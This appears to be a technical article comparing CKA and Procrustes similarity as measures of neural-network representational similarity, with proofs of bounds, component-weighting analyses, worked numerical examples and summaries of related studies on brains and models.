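The nuclear norm of the difference gives a bound on Procrustes distance that depends on dimension only when we convert the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams are interested in the Euclidean distance because it measures how differently linear decoders behave. With suitable scaling, its square equals the average squared difference between the outputs of the best linear readouts from the two networks, over random, uncorrelated targets. The bounds therefore imply that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. A small average difference guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when R_Δ is small. They also computed both distances for random pairs of 50 × 50 kernels, and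 some pairs with a high R_Δ had a large Procrustes distance but a small Euclidean one. They therefore call Procrustes distance the stricter of the two.

### What a high CKA guarantees

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, approached the same inequality from an engineering problem. When a company retrains a model that represents products or documents as vectors, the new vectors can preserve almost all the old inner products and still point in completely different directions. Systems built on the old vectors then stop working. Maystre and colleagues asked how well a rotation can repair this. In the notation used here, with D neurons per network, they proved that if ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F ≤ ε, then

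P(X, Y) ≤ (2D)^¼ √ε.

Neither kernel needs to have trace 1. The result is close to the lower bound of Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, which can be rearranged as P² ≤ √R_Δ · ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F. The difference of two kernels of rank D has rank at most 2D, so R_Δ is at most 2D, and substituting 2D for R_Δ gives the bound of Maystre and colleagues. They prove it with an extension of the Powers–Størmer inequality to other norms. They describe the 2024 result as limited to centered data, but its proof works for any positive semidefinite kernels, so this seems to be a difference in presentation.

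*Strict-Saddle Landscapes and Multi-Rank Geometry in Low-Tubal-Rank Tensor Sensing*, a 2026 paper on reconstructing multidimensional arrays from limited measurements, reaches the same bound. Let E = X − YQ be the mismatch that remains after the best rotation Q. The matrix EEᵀ has at most D nonzero eigenvalues, so ‖E‖_F⁴ ≤ D · ‖EEᵀ‖_F². Because Q is the best rotation, ‖EEᵀ‖_F² is also at most 2‖K_X − K_Y‖_F². Together, these inequalities give P⁴ ≤ 2Dε².

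Earlier bounds had the smallest singular value of X in the denominator, which makes them very weak for representations with some nearly unused directions. The new bound has no such term, and it also limits the average change per item. If the inner products between items change by δ in root mean square, the average squared distance between an item's old vector and its rotated new vector is at most √(2D) · δ, however many items there are. For unit vectors in 384 dimensions and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.28. Two perpendicular unit vectors have a squared distance of 2, so the guarantee is meaningful but not very strong.

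Maystre and colleagues give an example that reaches the bound exactly. Each network spreads its variance evenly over D directions, and the two networks share none of them. The bound therefore cannot be tightened in general, although the example only covers a pair whose Procrustes similarity is zero.

To turn the result into a statement about CKA, scale both kernels to Frobenius norm 1. The squared Euclidean distance between them is then 2(1 − CKA), as in the earlier formula relating CKA to Euclidean distance, so ε = √(2(1 − CKA)). The traces of the scaled kernels are √R(K_X) and √R(K_Y). Writing P² in terms of these traces and c, and using the fact that the average of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, gives

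1 − c ≤ √( D(1 − CKA) / √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)) ).

Unlike the rank bound, this one forces c towards 1 as CKA approaches 1.

How close CKA must be to 1 to guarantee a high c depends on D and on the participation ratios. If two layers with 768 neurons spread their variance evenly, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees a c of at least 0.9. If both layers instead have a participation ratio of 10, the same CKA guarantees a c of only at least 0.12, and CKA must be about 0.9999 to guarantee a c of at least 0.9.

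Those guarantees are weak at least partly because the two measures can differ widely. Suppose two networks share one direction, which carries half of the variance in each. Each spreads the other half evenly over 100 directions that the other network does not use. The Procrustes similarity is 0.5, but CKA is 0.25/0.2525 ≈ 0.990. With D = 101 and participation ratios of 3.96, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.498 on c, which is almost exact for this pair. Two networks can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 even when half of the variance in each lies in directions the other does not use.

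### What a high Procrustes similarity guarantees

An experiment in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* suggested that the implication is more reliable in the other direction. The reference data were recordings from the frontal eye field, a region of the frontal cortex, in monkeys that had to respond to either the color or the motion of moving dots. The researchers started from random Gaussian data of the same shape and adjusted its entries by gradient descent. They tried to bring CKA and an angular Procrustes score as close as possible to chosen pairs of values, such as one high and the other low, rather than maximize one score. The points where the optimization got stuck marked the limits of which combinations were possible with this dataset.

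Every pair of representations with a high Procrustes score also had a high CKA score, but some pairs with high CKA scores had much lower Procrustes scores. The angular score, 1 − (2/π) arccos c, is stricter than c itself. A threshold of 0.9 on the angular score requires c to be at least 0.988, an angle of at most 9°, while the same threshold on c allows angles up to 26°.

The outline is an estimate from one reference dataset, and gradient descent may have missed some combinations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams say their bounds formalize the finding, but they prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small Euclidean distance between trace-1 kernels, and a small distance between these kernels does not always imply a high CKA.

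A simple pair of spectra demonstrates the difference. Let X spread its variance evenly over 1,000 directions. Let Y have the same directions, but take 10% of the variance from each of them and give all of it to one direction. With the total variance set to 1, each direction of X has a variance of 0.001. In Y, 999 directions have a variance of 0.0009 and one has 0.1009. The kernels share their eigenvectors, so the singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the products of matching variances, and

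c = 999 · √(0.001 · 0.0009) + √(0.001 · 0.1009) ≈ 0.958.

CKA uses the products themselves, whose sum is 0.001. The Frobenius norms of the two kernels are 0.0316 and 0.1048, so

CKA = 0.001 / (0.0316 · 0.1048) ≈ 0.302.

Two representations with a Procrustes similarity of 0.958 can therefore have a CKA of only 0.302. In the identity, the participation ratio is 917 for the overlap, 1,000 for K_X and 91 for K_Y. The overlap's ratio is about three times the geometric mean of the other two, which is 302, so c² is about three times CKA.

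The number of directions has a large effect on CKA but a small effect on c. If X has equal variance in n directions, and Y is the same except that a share p of the total variance is moved to one direction, then CKA = 1/√(1 + (n − 1)p²). The table uses p = 10% throughout.

| Number of directions | Procrustes similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.958 |
| 100 | 0.972 | 0.709 |
| 1,000 | 0.958 | 0.302 |
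| 10,000 | 0.952 | 0.100 |

As n grows, c approaches √0.9 ≈ 0.949 while CKA goes to zero. Moving a smaller share brings the limit of c as close to 1 as we like, and CKA still goes to zero. Therefore, no threshold below 1 for Procrustes similarity guarantees a positive minimum CKA for networks of every size.

The trace-1 bound holds for this pair, but it limits the distance between the kernels without accounting for their size. In the example with 1,000 directions, P² is 0.084 and R_Δ is about 4, so the squared Euclidean distance must lie between 0.0018 and 0.083. It is actually 0.010, which gives a distance of 0.1. This is small for trace-1 kernels, which can be up to √2 apart. However, the two kernels have Frobenius norms of 0.03 and 0.10, so the distance between them is about as large as the norm of the larger one. CKA divides by these norms and compares only the kernels' directions. When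 both kernels are scaled to Frobenius norm 1, the distance between them is 1.18.

A flat spectrum with 1,000 directions is an extreme case for a trained layer, but researchers can produce one by whitening, a preprocessing step that gives every principal component the same variance.

The same reasoning also shows when a high Procrustes similarity does guarantee a high CKA. The Frobenius norm of a trace-1 kernel is 1/√R(K_X), so kernels with few effective dimensions can't be very small. The squared distance between two kernels is at least 2(1 − CKA) times the product of their norms. By the trace-1 bound and the fact that R_Δ is at least 2, it is at most 2(1 − c²). Therefore

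1 − CKA ≤ (1 − c²) · √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)).

For two representations with participation ratios of 5, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guarantees a CKA of at least 0.88. This could explain the result with the monkey recordings if a few components carried most of the variance in both the recordings and the optimized data. For the pair with 1,000 directions, the right-hand side is about 25, so the inequality places no limit on CKA.

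## How much large and small variance directions count

CKA squares the singular values before summing them and Procrustes similarity does not, so the two scores weight a representation's principal components differently. We can measure these weights by corrupting one component and comparing the result with the original representation. Procrustes similarity falls in proportion to the component's variance, and CKA falls in proportion to the square of that variance. The largest components therefore dominate CKA, and small ones barely affect it.

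### Replacing one component with noise

Cloos, Li and colleagues derived these results in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They start by writing X as a sum of its principal components,

X = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

Each v_i is a direction in neuron space, and σ_i is its singular value. The unit vector u_i has one entry per input, which gives that input's relative position along v_i. The squares λ_i = σ_i² are the eigenvalues of K_X and are proportional to the variances along these directions, so a component's share of Σλ_i is its share of the total variance.

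We damage component k by replacing u_k with a random unit vector g, and call the result Y. The variance along v_k stays the same, but each input's position along v_k is now random. If g is orthogonal to every u_i, we can derive the scores in three steps.

1. The noise contributes nothing to the cross-covariance, so XᵀY = Σ_{i≠k} λ_i v_i v_iᵀ. Its singular values are all the λ_i except λ_k.
2. The nuclear norm of XᵀY is therefore Σλ_i − λ_k. Both ‖X‖_F² and ‖Y‖_F² equal Σλ_i, which gives c = 1 − λ_k/Σλ_i.
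3. The squared Frobenius norm of XᵀY is Σλ_i² − λ_k². Both kernel matrices have a squared norm of Σλ_i², which gives CKA = 1 − λ_k²/Σλ_i².

In the toy case, X has eigenvalues of 8 and 2. Four centered inputs allow only one more direction, (1, 1, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to both components. Replacing the smaller component with it gives a c of 0.8 and a CKA of 64/68 ≈ 0.941. Replacing the larger one gives a c of 0.2 and a CKA of 0.059.

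The contrast is greater for a layer with many components. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons, like BERT's, and its variances follow the power law λ_i = 1/i, so the second component has half the variance of the first and the tenth has a tenth. The table shows the scores after we replace one component. The angular scores are 1 − (2/π) arccos c and 1 − (2/π) arccos(CKA).

| Component replaced | Share of variance | Procrustes similarity | Angular Procrustes | CKA | Angular CKA |
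|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 0.862 | 0.661 | 0.392 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 1.38% | 0.986 | 0.894 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.9986 | 0.966 | 0.99994 | 0.993 |

Component 100 has a tenth of the variance of component 10. Replacing component 100 lowers Procrustes similarity by a tenth as much as replacing component 10, but lowers CKA by only a hundredth as much.

Replacing a component lowers CKA more than it lowers Procrustes similarity when λ_k²/Σλ_i² is greater than λ_k/Σλ_i. This happens when the component's share of the variance is above 1/R(K_X), where R(K_X) is the participation ratio of K_X. In the power-law layer, R(K_X) is 31.7, so only the first four components exceed the threshold of 3.2%. The other 764 count for less in CKA than in Procrustes similarity, although together they hold 71% of the variance.

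#### The effect of the arccosine

The arccosine makes both scores more sensitive to small components, because its slope becomes infinite as its argument approaches 1. For a small loss p, arccos(1 − p) is close to √(2p). A component's effect on the Procrustes angle is therefore proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. In the table, replacing component 100 lowers the angular Procrustes score about a third as much as replacing component 10 does. The arccosine also turns CKA's quadratic dependence on variance into a linear one.

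The arccosine doesn't change the ranking of individual pairs of representations, but it changes how far a score falls below 1 when only low-variance components differ. This matters when a fixed threshold defines a good score.

#### The approximation

A random vector is never exactly orthogonal to all the other components. With 1,000 inputs, its inner product with any particular u_i is typically about 0.03, and Cloos and colleagues treat these overlaps as zero. Together, though, they can raise Procrustes similarity, because the best rotation uses every chance match between the noise and the original. The formula for c is therefore a lower bound. If a layer has almost as many components as there are inputs, most of g lies in the space that the u_i span, and replacing a small component lowers c by only a little more than half of what the formula predicts. The approximation is accurate only when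 there are many more inputs than neurons.

Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on recordings from five experiments with monkeys, replacing one component at a time. CKA scores closely followed the predicted quadratic curve, and Procrustes similarity scores followed the predicted straight line.

### Deleting components

Deleting components requires no approximation. Let Y keep some of the components of X and set the others to zero. The singular values of XᵀY are then the λ_i of the kept components. Their sum is the numerator of c, and it is also ‖Y‖_F². Dividing it by ‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F gives

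c = √(Σ_kept λ_i / Σ λ_i).

For CKA, the numerator is the sum of the kept λ_i², which is also ‖K_Y‖_F², so

CKA = √(Σ_kept λ_i² / Σ λ_i²).

The square roots appear because deletion also shrinks Y, and both measures divide by the size of Y. So deleting a small component changes either measure about half as much as replacing it with noise.

Suppose we keep only the 23 largest components of the power-law layer and delete the other 745. The λ_i = 1/i add up to 7.222 over all 768 components and to 3.734 over the first 23. The λ_i² add up to 1.644 and 1.602. This gives

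c = √(3.734/7.222) ≈ 0.719

CKA = √(1.602/1.644) ≈ 0.987.

The copy has lost 97% of its components and 48% of its variance, yet its CKA with the original is almost perfect.

These scores, 0.987 for CKA and 0.719 for Procrustes similarity, are also the highest that any representation Y can reach with X if none of Y's neurons correlate with the small components deleted from X. A researcher can therefore calculate from a layer's spectrum alone how much of that layer another network could lack at a given score. For this layer, another network could reach a CKA of 0.987 without any of the last 745 components.

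Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, deleted the largest components instead, using synthetic data with λ_i proportional to 1/i², a steeper spectrum than in the example above. Deleting the largest component reduced CKA with the original to 0.273 (the formula gives 0.276), and deleting the ten largest reduced it to 0.016 (the formula also gives 0.016). Raju's Procrustes scores were 0.389 and 0.055. These match the share of variance kept, so they correspond to c², and the values of c are 0.62 and 0.23. Even on the c² scale, losing the largest components lowers CKA much more than Procrustes similarity.

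### Training noise to match brain recordings

The formulas describe copies of a representation with one kind of damage. Cloos and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with random data and making it more similar to each of the five sets of monkey recordings. They used the gradient-based method described earlier for finding the possible combinations of scores, but maximized one score at a time.

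| Brain region | Neurons | Variable to decode |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether the task was to judge color or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether the task was to judge color or motion |
| Primary motor cortex | 141 | Direction of reach, out of eight |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 168 | Category of the object shown, out of eight |
| Visual areas V1 and V2 | 205 | Whether the image showed a texture or noise |

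#### The order in which components appear

As the score rose, they used linear regression to measure how well the synthetic data predicted each principal component of the recordings. They counted a component as captured once the fit was halfway between its initial and maximum values.

As the score rose, the largest component appeared first under both CKA and angular Procrustes, but the smaller ones appeared at different scores under the two measures. For the prefrontal recordings, a component with about 1% of the variance appeared at a much lower score under angular Procrustes than under CKA. Small components also appeared at lower scores under angular CKA than under plain CKA, as expected from the arccosine argument.

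Cloos and colleagues show why with a simpler, two-dimensional example. They built four reference datasets with the same variance in the first component and less and less in the second. When the variances were about equal, synthetic data optimized for either measure captured the two components together. As the second component's variance shrank, data optimized for angular Procrustes still captured it early, while data optimized for CKA didn't capture it until the score was very high.

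The deletion formulas give the score that synthetic data can reach without the second component. If that component holds 1% of the variance, data that lack it entirely can reach a CKA of 0.99995 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.995, but an angular Procrustes score of only 0.936. An optimizer that stops at a CKA of 0.999 may therefore produce data that lack the second component.

Part of the gap between the measures comes from the arccosine, because a given score on the angular scale requires closer agreement. The order in which components are captured depends on the optimizer as well as the measure, which Cloos and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Gradient descent may capture a component late because its gradient is small, even if capturing it would raise the score.

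Replacing the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variance along each principal component hardly changed the scores at which components appeared. The order in which they appear therefore depends mainly on the target's spectrum and little on the content of the neural responses.

#### High scores without the task variable

At each stage, Cloos and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to decode the task variable from the synthetic data. They recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy on the real recordings.

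The score that was good enough varied with the measure and the dataset. For the prefrontal recordings, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across the six measures tested. An angular Procrustes score just above 0.5 was enough for these recordings, but the frontal eye field recordings required more than 0.8.

For the frontal eye field, decoding stayed below the level of the real recordings even when CKA was close to its maximum of 1. The same was true for ordinary linear regression without cross-validation. The deletion formulas help explain the CKA result. In the prefrontal cortex and frontal eye field recordings, a decoder needed at least several principal components to recover everything about the task, and some of these components have too little variance to affect CKA much.

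The experiment shows that a representation can have near-perfect CKA with another and still lack task information. It doesn't show how often this happens between trained networks, because the representation was optimized only for a high CKA score. A network trained on the task has to represent the task variable somewhere, whether or not that variable affects CKA.

### CKA as agreement between linear readouts

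CKA's emphasis on large components can also be interpreted in terms of decoding. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams proved in 2024 that linear CKA equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks, under a particular definition of "best". A neuron in the next layer computes a linear readout before applying its nonlinearity.

1. Choose a target z, a list with one number for each of the M inputs. For the first network, find the weights w that maximize zᵀXw/M − (b/2)‖w‖². The first term rewards a readout Xw that follows the target. The second penalizes large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty.
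2. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(bM), so the best readout is K_X z/(bM). For the second network, it is K_Y z/(bM).
3. The agreement between the readouts is their inner product, zᵀK_X K_Y z/(bM)².
4. Average this over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, and the average agreement is Tr(K_X K_Y)/(bM)².
5. Tr(K_X K_Y) equals ‖XᵀY‖_F², the numerator of CKA. Dividing the average agreement by the geometric mean of each network's average agreement with itself cancels the factor bM and gives CKA.

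The weighting comes from step 2, where the readout is proportional to K_X z = Σ λ_i (u_iᵀz) u_i. A random target z has the same average size along every u_i, but the readout multiplies its component along u_i by λ_i. The average squared size of the result is therefore λ_i², which is the weight in the perturbation formula.

This happens because following a target along a direction in which the neurons barely vary requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. In the toy case, a target that separates input 1 from input 2 is multiplied by 8 in the first network and by 2 in the second. A target that separates inputs 3 and 4 is multiplied by 2 in both. Multiplying the two networks' factors for each target gives 16 and 4, which add up to the CKA numerator of 20.

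If we penalize the size of the readout Xw instead of the weights, every component with any variance counts equally, and the normalized average agreement becomes a version of CCA. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared error plus the squared size of the weights, lies between the two. As its penalty grows, its readouts become proportional to those in step 2. CKA therefore describes what a heavily regularized linear decoder would extract. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams note that a penalty on the weights could represent the resources a brain needs to build and maintain strong synapses.

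#### What the average leaves out

CKA averages over all targets, so a high score doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular task. In the power-law example, the CKA is 0.987, but the readout from the truncated copy is zero for a task that depends only on component 24. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams also derive the best and worst agreement over all unit-length targets, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). Both are easy to compute and could accompany the average.

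The assumption of uncorrelated targets is also unrealistic for many tasks, because it means that knowing the correct answer for one photograph of a dog doesn't help predict the answer for another. For targets with a general covariance K_z, the average agreement is proportional to Tr(K_X K_z K_Y). Researchers interested in a particular family of tasks can use this formula to give more weight to the components those tasks require.

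#### Procrustes distance and readouts

Unlike CKA, Procrustes similarity has no interpretation as a simple average over readouts. The bounds on trace-1 kernels still guarantee that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between readouts, but the converse holds only when the kernels differ in few dimensions.

The power-law layer and its truncated copy don't meet that condition, because the participation ratio of their kernel difference is about 34. With both kernels scaled to trace 1, the average squared difference between their readouts is 0.028, while their squared Procrustes distance is 0.56. Both quantities can be as large as 2. The many small discrepancies add up in the Procrustes distance, but they nearly vanish in the readout difference because they are squared.

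#### Other decoders and internal organization

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) extends the decoding view beyond these linear readouts. It defines similarity relative to a family of predictors, and treats CKA and Procrustes analysis as estimates of the information that a restricted family can use. Two representations that differ under a rigid family of predictors may be equivalent under a more flexible one. Low similarity under either measure therefore doesn't prove that one network lacks information that the other has.

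Two networks whose readouts agree perfectly could still distribute the computation differently across their neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a loss term that pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. CKA between specialized and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks. A Procrustes score was 0.941, compared with 0.950 between ordinary networks, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the specialized networks used more class-specific pathways and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%). Giving small components more weight would not necessarily reveal such a difference, since neither measure depends on which neurons carry which directions.

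### Whether small components should count

The case for CKA's weighting is that small components may be mostly noise. Kornblith and colleagues show where the weighting enters when two networks differ in more than one component. Let μ_j and w_j be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K_Y, corresponding to λ_i and u_i for K_X. Then

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_iᵀw_j)² / √(Σλ_i² · Σμ_j²).

CKA compares every component of one network with every component of the other and weights each match by the product of the two components' variances. The squared form of CCA adds up the same matches without these weights.

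To test whether the large components are the ones that networks share, they trained two networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They then multiplied each eigenvector of one network's kernel matrix by the other network's kernel matrix. If the networks share a component, the second matrix should stretch the eigenvector about as much as the first does and barely rotate it. This happened only for the largest components. In the layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared space had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

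This supports using a measure that emphasizes large components for recognizing networks that have learned the same task. It is weaker evidence that the remaining components are noise. They could hold information that each network uses differently, in which case ignoring them would hide a real difference.

Random noise in the responses provides a clearer argument for CKA. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) derives how such noise affects comparisons between image and text models on descriptions or pictures of the same scenes. If a representation is the sum of a signal with covariance B and independent noise with covariance W, then with enough inputs the noise leaves the cross-covariance with the other network unchanged and multiplies CKA by ‖B‖_F/‖B + W‖_F. By the same argument, it multiplies Procrustes similarity by √(Tr B/Tr(B + W)).

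For example, suppose two networks of 768 neurons carry the same signal, spread evenly over ten directions. Each network also has its own independent noise, with the same total variance as the signal.

| Where the noise lies in each network | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 768 directions | 0.962 | 0.5 |
| In one direction outside the signal | 0.091 | 0.5 |

Procrustes similarity depends only on the total amount of noise, so it is 0.5 in both cases. Noise spread thinly over many directions barely changes CKA, but noise concentrated in one large component brings it nearly to zero. The argument for CKA therefore holds when the noise is in the tail of the spectrum, but it favors Procrustes when the noise dominates the spectrum.

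Raju tested the first situation on synthetic data with 512 dimensions, of which the top 34 held 90% of the variance. Adding weak noise to the other 478 left CKA with the original data above 0.999, and CKA fell only when the noise was much stronger. In real neural data, Cloos and colleagues found that a decoder recovered the task variable slightly more accurately after they removed the smallest components from the prefrontal recordings, which hints that those components hindered decoding of that variable.

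The argument against CKA's weighting is that a network can rely on a component with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024) measure how strongly a network represents a feature, such as whether a sentence contains a given phrase, by the fraction of the activations' variance that a linear regression on the feature's values explains. They also report evidence that the representations play a causal role in how the network computes its output from each feature.

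*Representation biases* (2025) applies this idea to a network that classifies inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one. Both classifications are binary and linear from the same layer, so the features have equivalent roles there. Yet the easy feature explains more than 50% of the layer's variance, and the hard one only about 5%.

The replacement formulas show how this would change the two scores. Suppose the easy feature is one component with 50% of the variance, the hard feature is another with 5%, and the rest is spread across too many components to affect CKA.

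| Feature replaced with noise | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A network that had lost the hard feature could no longer do half of its job, but its CKA with the original would be 0.99. Procrustes similarity reduces the imbalance but still gives the easy feature ten times the weight of the hard one. CCA ignores variance altogether, so it would treat the features equally, but it would also give full weight to every component that contains only noise.

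Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure matters little when tasks are hard. They prove that if two networks need all their neurons for a task and match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, then their individual neurons in the earlier layer also match. If the networks use the common ReLU nonlinearity, the neurons match up to a rescaling. But CKA and Procrustes similarity respond differently to rescaling, as in the toy pair, which scores 0.857 on CKA and 0.949 on Procrustes similarity.

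In practice, the effect of CKA's weighting can be modest. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares CKA with representational similarity analysis on human brain responses to scenes. The two sets of alignment scores had a correlation of 0.91 across all brain regions, but CKA's scores were higher in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a higher visual region, and lower in early visual areas. The paper's explanation is that CKA is sensitive to a few dominant components, which are often stronger in higher regions, while early vision relies more on fine, high-dimensional structure.

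## How the same pairs come out in opposite orders

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two networks, B or C, is more like a reference network. The two measures disagree if B has the higher CKA with the reference and C has the higher Procrustes similarity. The participation-ratio identity derived earlier gives the exact condition for this. It can be written as c² = CKA · φ, where

φ = R(XᵀY) / √(R(K_X) R(K_Y)).

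We can call φ the dimension factor. It is the effective number of dimensions in the overlap, divided by the geometric mean of the effective numbers of dimensions in the two networks. If B has the higher CKA, then C has the higher Procrustes similarity exactly when

φ_C / φ_B > CKA_B / CKA_C.

For the order to reverse, C's advantage in the dimension factor must outweigh B's advantage in CKA. When the two CKA scores are almost equal, the right-hand side is close to 1, so a small difference between the dimension factors is enough to reverse the order. R(K_X) cancels when both candidates share a reference, so only the candidates' spectra and their overlaps with the reference matter.

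### Losing the small components or shrinking the large one

Let the reference have eleven principal components, with a variance of 10 for the first and 1 for each of the others. Candidate B keeps the first component and loses the other ten. Candidate C keeps all eleven directions, but its first component has a variance of only 1. All three networks share their singular vectors, so each singular value of the cross-covariance is the square root of a product of matching variances. There is one of them for B, equal to 10. For C, there is one of √10 and ten of 1. The scores are

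- CKA_B = 100 / (√110 · √100) and CKA_C = 20 / (√110 · √11)
- c_B = 10 / √(20 · 10) and c_C = (√10 + 10) / √(20 · 11).

The reference has a participation ratio of 400/110 ≈ 3.64. The table gives the rest.

| Quantity | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.954 | 0.575 |
| Participation ratio of the candidate | 1 | 11 |
| Participation ratio of the overlap | 1 | 8.66 |
| Dimension factor φ | 0.524 | 1.370 |
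| c² = CKA · φ | 0.500 | 0.787 |
| Procrustes similarity c | 0.707 | 0.887 |

B's CKA is 1.66 times C's, but C's dimension factor is 2.61 times B's, so the order reverses.

B has lost half of the reference's variance and ten of its eleven directions, but its CKA stays high because the first component contributes 100 of the 110 in the sum of squared variances. C has kept all eleven directions, so any linear readout of the reference also works on C once the readout's weight on the first direction is about three times as large. But B is the better match if the ten small components are noise, because it has kept the whole signal, while in C the signal is no larger than any one of the noise components.

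The order reverses for any first variance in C between 0 and 4.5, so the example doesn't depend on a careful choice of numbers. Above 4.5, C is the closer match by both measures.

### A spike or a missing half

In the second example, the reference spreads its variance evenly over 1,000 directions. One candidate is the spiked representation from the section on bounds, with 10% of its variance moved to a single direction. The other candidate keeps 500 of the reference's directions unchanged and deletes the other 500.

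| Quantity | Spiked candidate | Half-deleted candidate |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.302 | 0.707 |
| Participation ratio of the candidate | 91 | 500 |
| Participation ratio of the overlap | 917 | 500 |
| Dimension factor φ | 3.04 | 0.707 |
| Procrustes similarity c | 0.958 | 0.707 |

The half-deleted candidate has 2.34 times the CKA of the spiked one, but the spiked candidate has 4.30 times the dimension factor, so Procrustes again reverses CKA's ranking and places the spiked candidate closer. In the first example, losing ten small components hardly changed CKA. Here one dominant direction lowers it sharply, even though the other 999 have lost only a tenth of their variance. Calling Procrustes the stricter measure in general is therefore misleading.

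Here too, the two measures disagree over a wide range. The half-deleted candidate has the higher CKA once the spike holds more than about 3.2% of the variance, but it has the lower Procrustes similarity until the spike holds about 53%.

Yamins and Nayebi describe an extreme version of this, in which ridge regression predicts one network in a pair perfectly from the other while CKA tends to zero. Similarly, ordinary linear regression predicts the reference perfectly from the spiked candidate, however many directions there are.

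### Reversals in published comparisons

#### Recurrent networks and monkey recordings

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks with three architectures and three nonlinearities on simplified versions of two tasks that monkeys had performed, and compared them with recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and frontal eye field. The similarity measures disagreed about which networks were most like the recordings. The paper also studies linear regression, so this disagreement is not only between CKA and Procrustes.

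The measures also disagreed about whether the networks did better than two baselines. One baseline compares some of the recorded neurons with others from the same dataset. The other averages each neuron's activity over all experimental conditions, leaving only the time course they share, and compares the result with the original recordings.

The condition-average baseline shows how such a disagreement can arise. Averaging over conditions deletes part of the data, so the deletion formulas apply. Suppose the common time course is a single component with half of the variance, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 other components. The baseline is then 0.707 for Procrustes similarity but 0.990 for CKA. A network that scores 0.98 on both measures would score above the Procrustes baseline but below the CKA baseline.

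#### Speech models and vowels

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) ranked 27 representations by both measures. The representations came from speech and audio models, audio compression networks, simple spectral features, untrained networks and a model trained on images. They used recordings in fifteen languages and treated each vowel category as one input. They compared each representation with the vowels' positions on a plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which phoneticians measure directly from the sound.

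The rankings by CKA and Procrustes had a correlation of 0.944 over all 27 representations. Without the untrained networks and the image model, 16 representations remained, and the correlation fell to 0.779, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.92. Much of the agreement over the full set therefore came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. CKA ranked a compression network and a model trained on music higher than Procrustes did, and ranked a speech model trained on transcriptions lower. Both measures still placed pretrained models above spectral features on average.

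Differences between the spectra may not explain all of these changes. Khaous and Wisniewski projected the representations to two dimensions before computing Procrustes distance, because the reference has only two. Neither measure requires this projection, which can discard variance.

#### Text embeddings of scientific papers

Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten models that turn a paper's title and abstract into a vector. Treny Ortega ranked the 45 pairs of models by similarity, once with CKA and once with Procrustes, in each of 130 groups of papers (26 research areas in each of five periods). The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.891 and ranged from 0.793 to 0.960.

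These correlations are high, but they still allow many reversals. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.891 means that the measures rank two pairs in opposite orders about one time in seven, and a correlation of 0.793 means they do so about one time in five. Some of these reversals could come from estimation, since Treny Ortega corrected CKA for the limited number of papers but did not correct Procrustes similarity.

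#### Layers with almost equal CKA

Reversals happen most easily when the pairs have nearly equal CKA scores. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), a paper on making smaller language models from larger ones, compares the 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B with those of a second 24-layer model. CKA was close to 1 between almost any two layers from about the 4th to the 22nd, and only 12.5% of layers had their best match at the same depth. With scores this close, tiny differences determine the CKA ranking. The paper also fitted a rotation and a scale factor to each pair of layers at the same depth, and the fit was worst at layers 3 to 5. These layers also looked distinct under CKA, so the two measures agreed on the one clear difference.

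### Scale and choice of formula

Some disagreements come from the overall size of the activations rather than from the spectra, because Procrustes distance without normalization depends on that size, as the toy case showed. Size can also hide a reversal. In the first example above, the squared unnormalized distance from the reference is 10 for B and 4.7 for C, so C is closer. Doubling all of C's activations raises its squared distance to 11.4. B is then closer by unnormalized Procrustes distance as well as by CKA, although C still has the higher Procrustes similarity.

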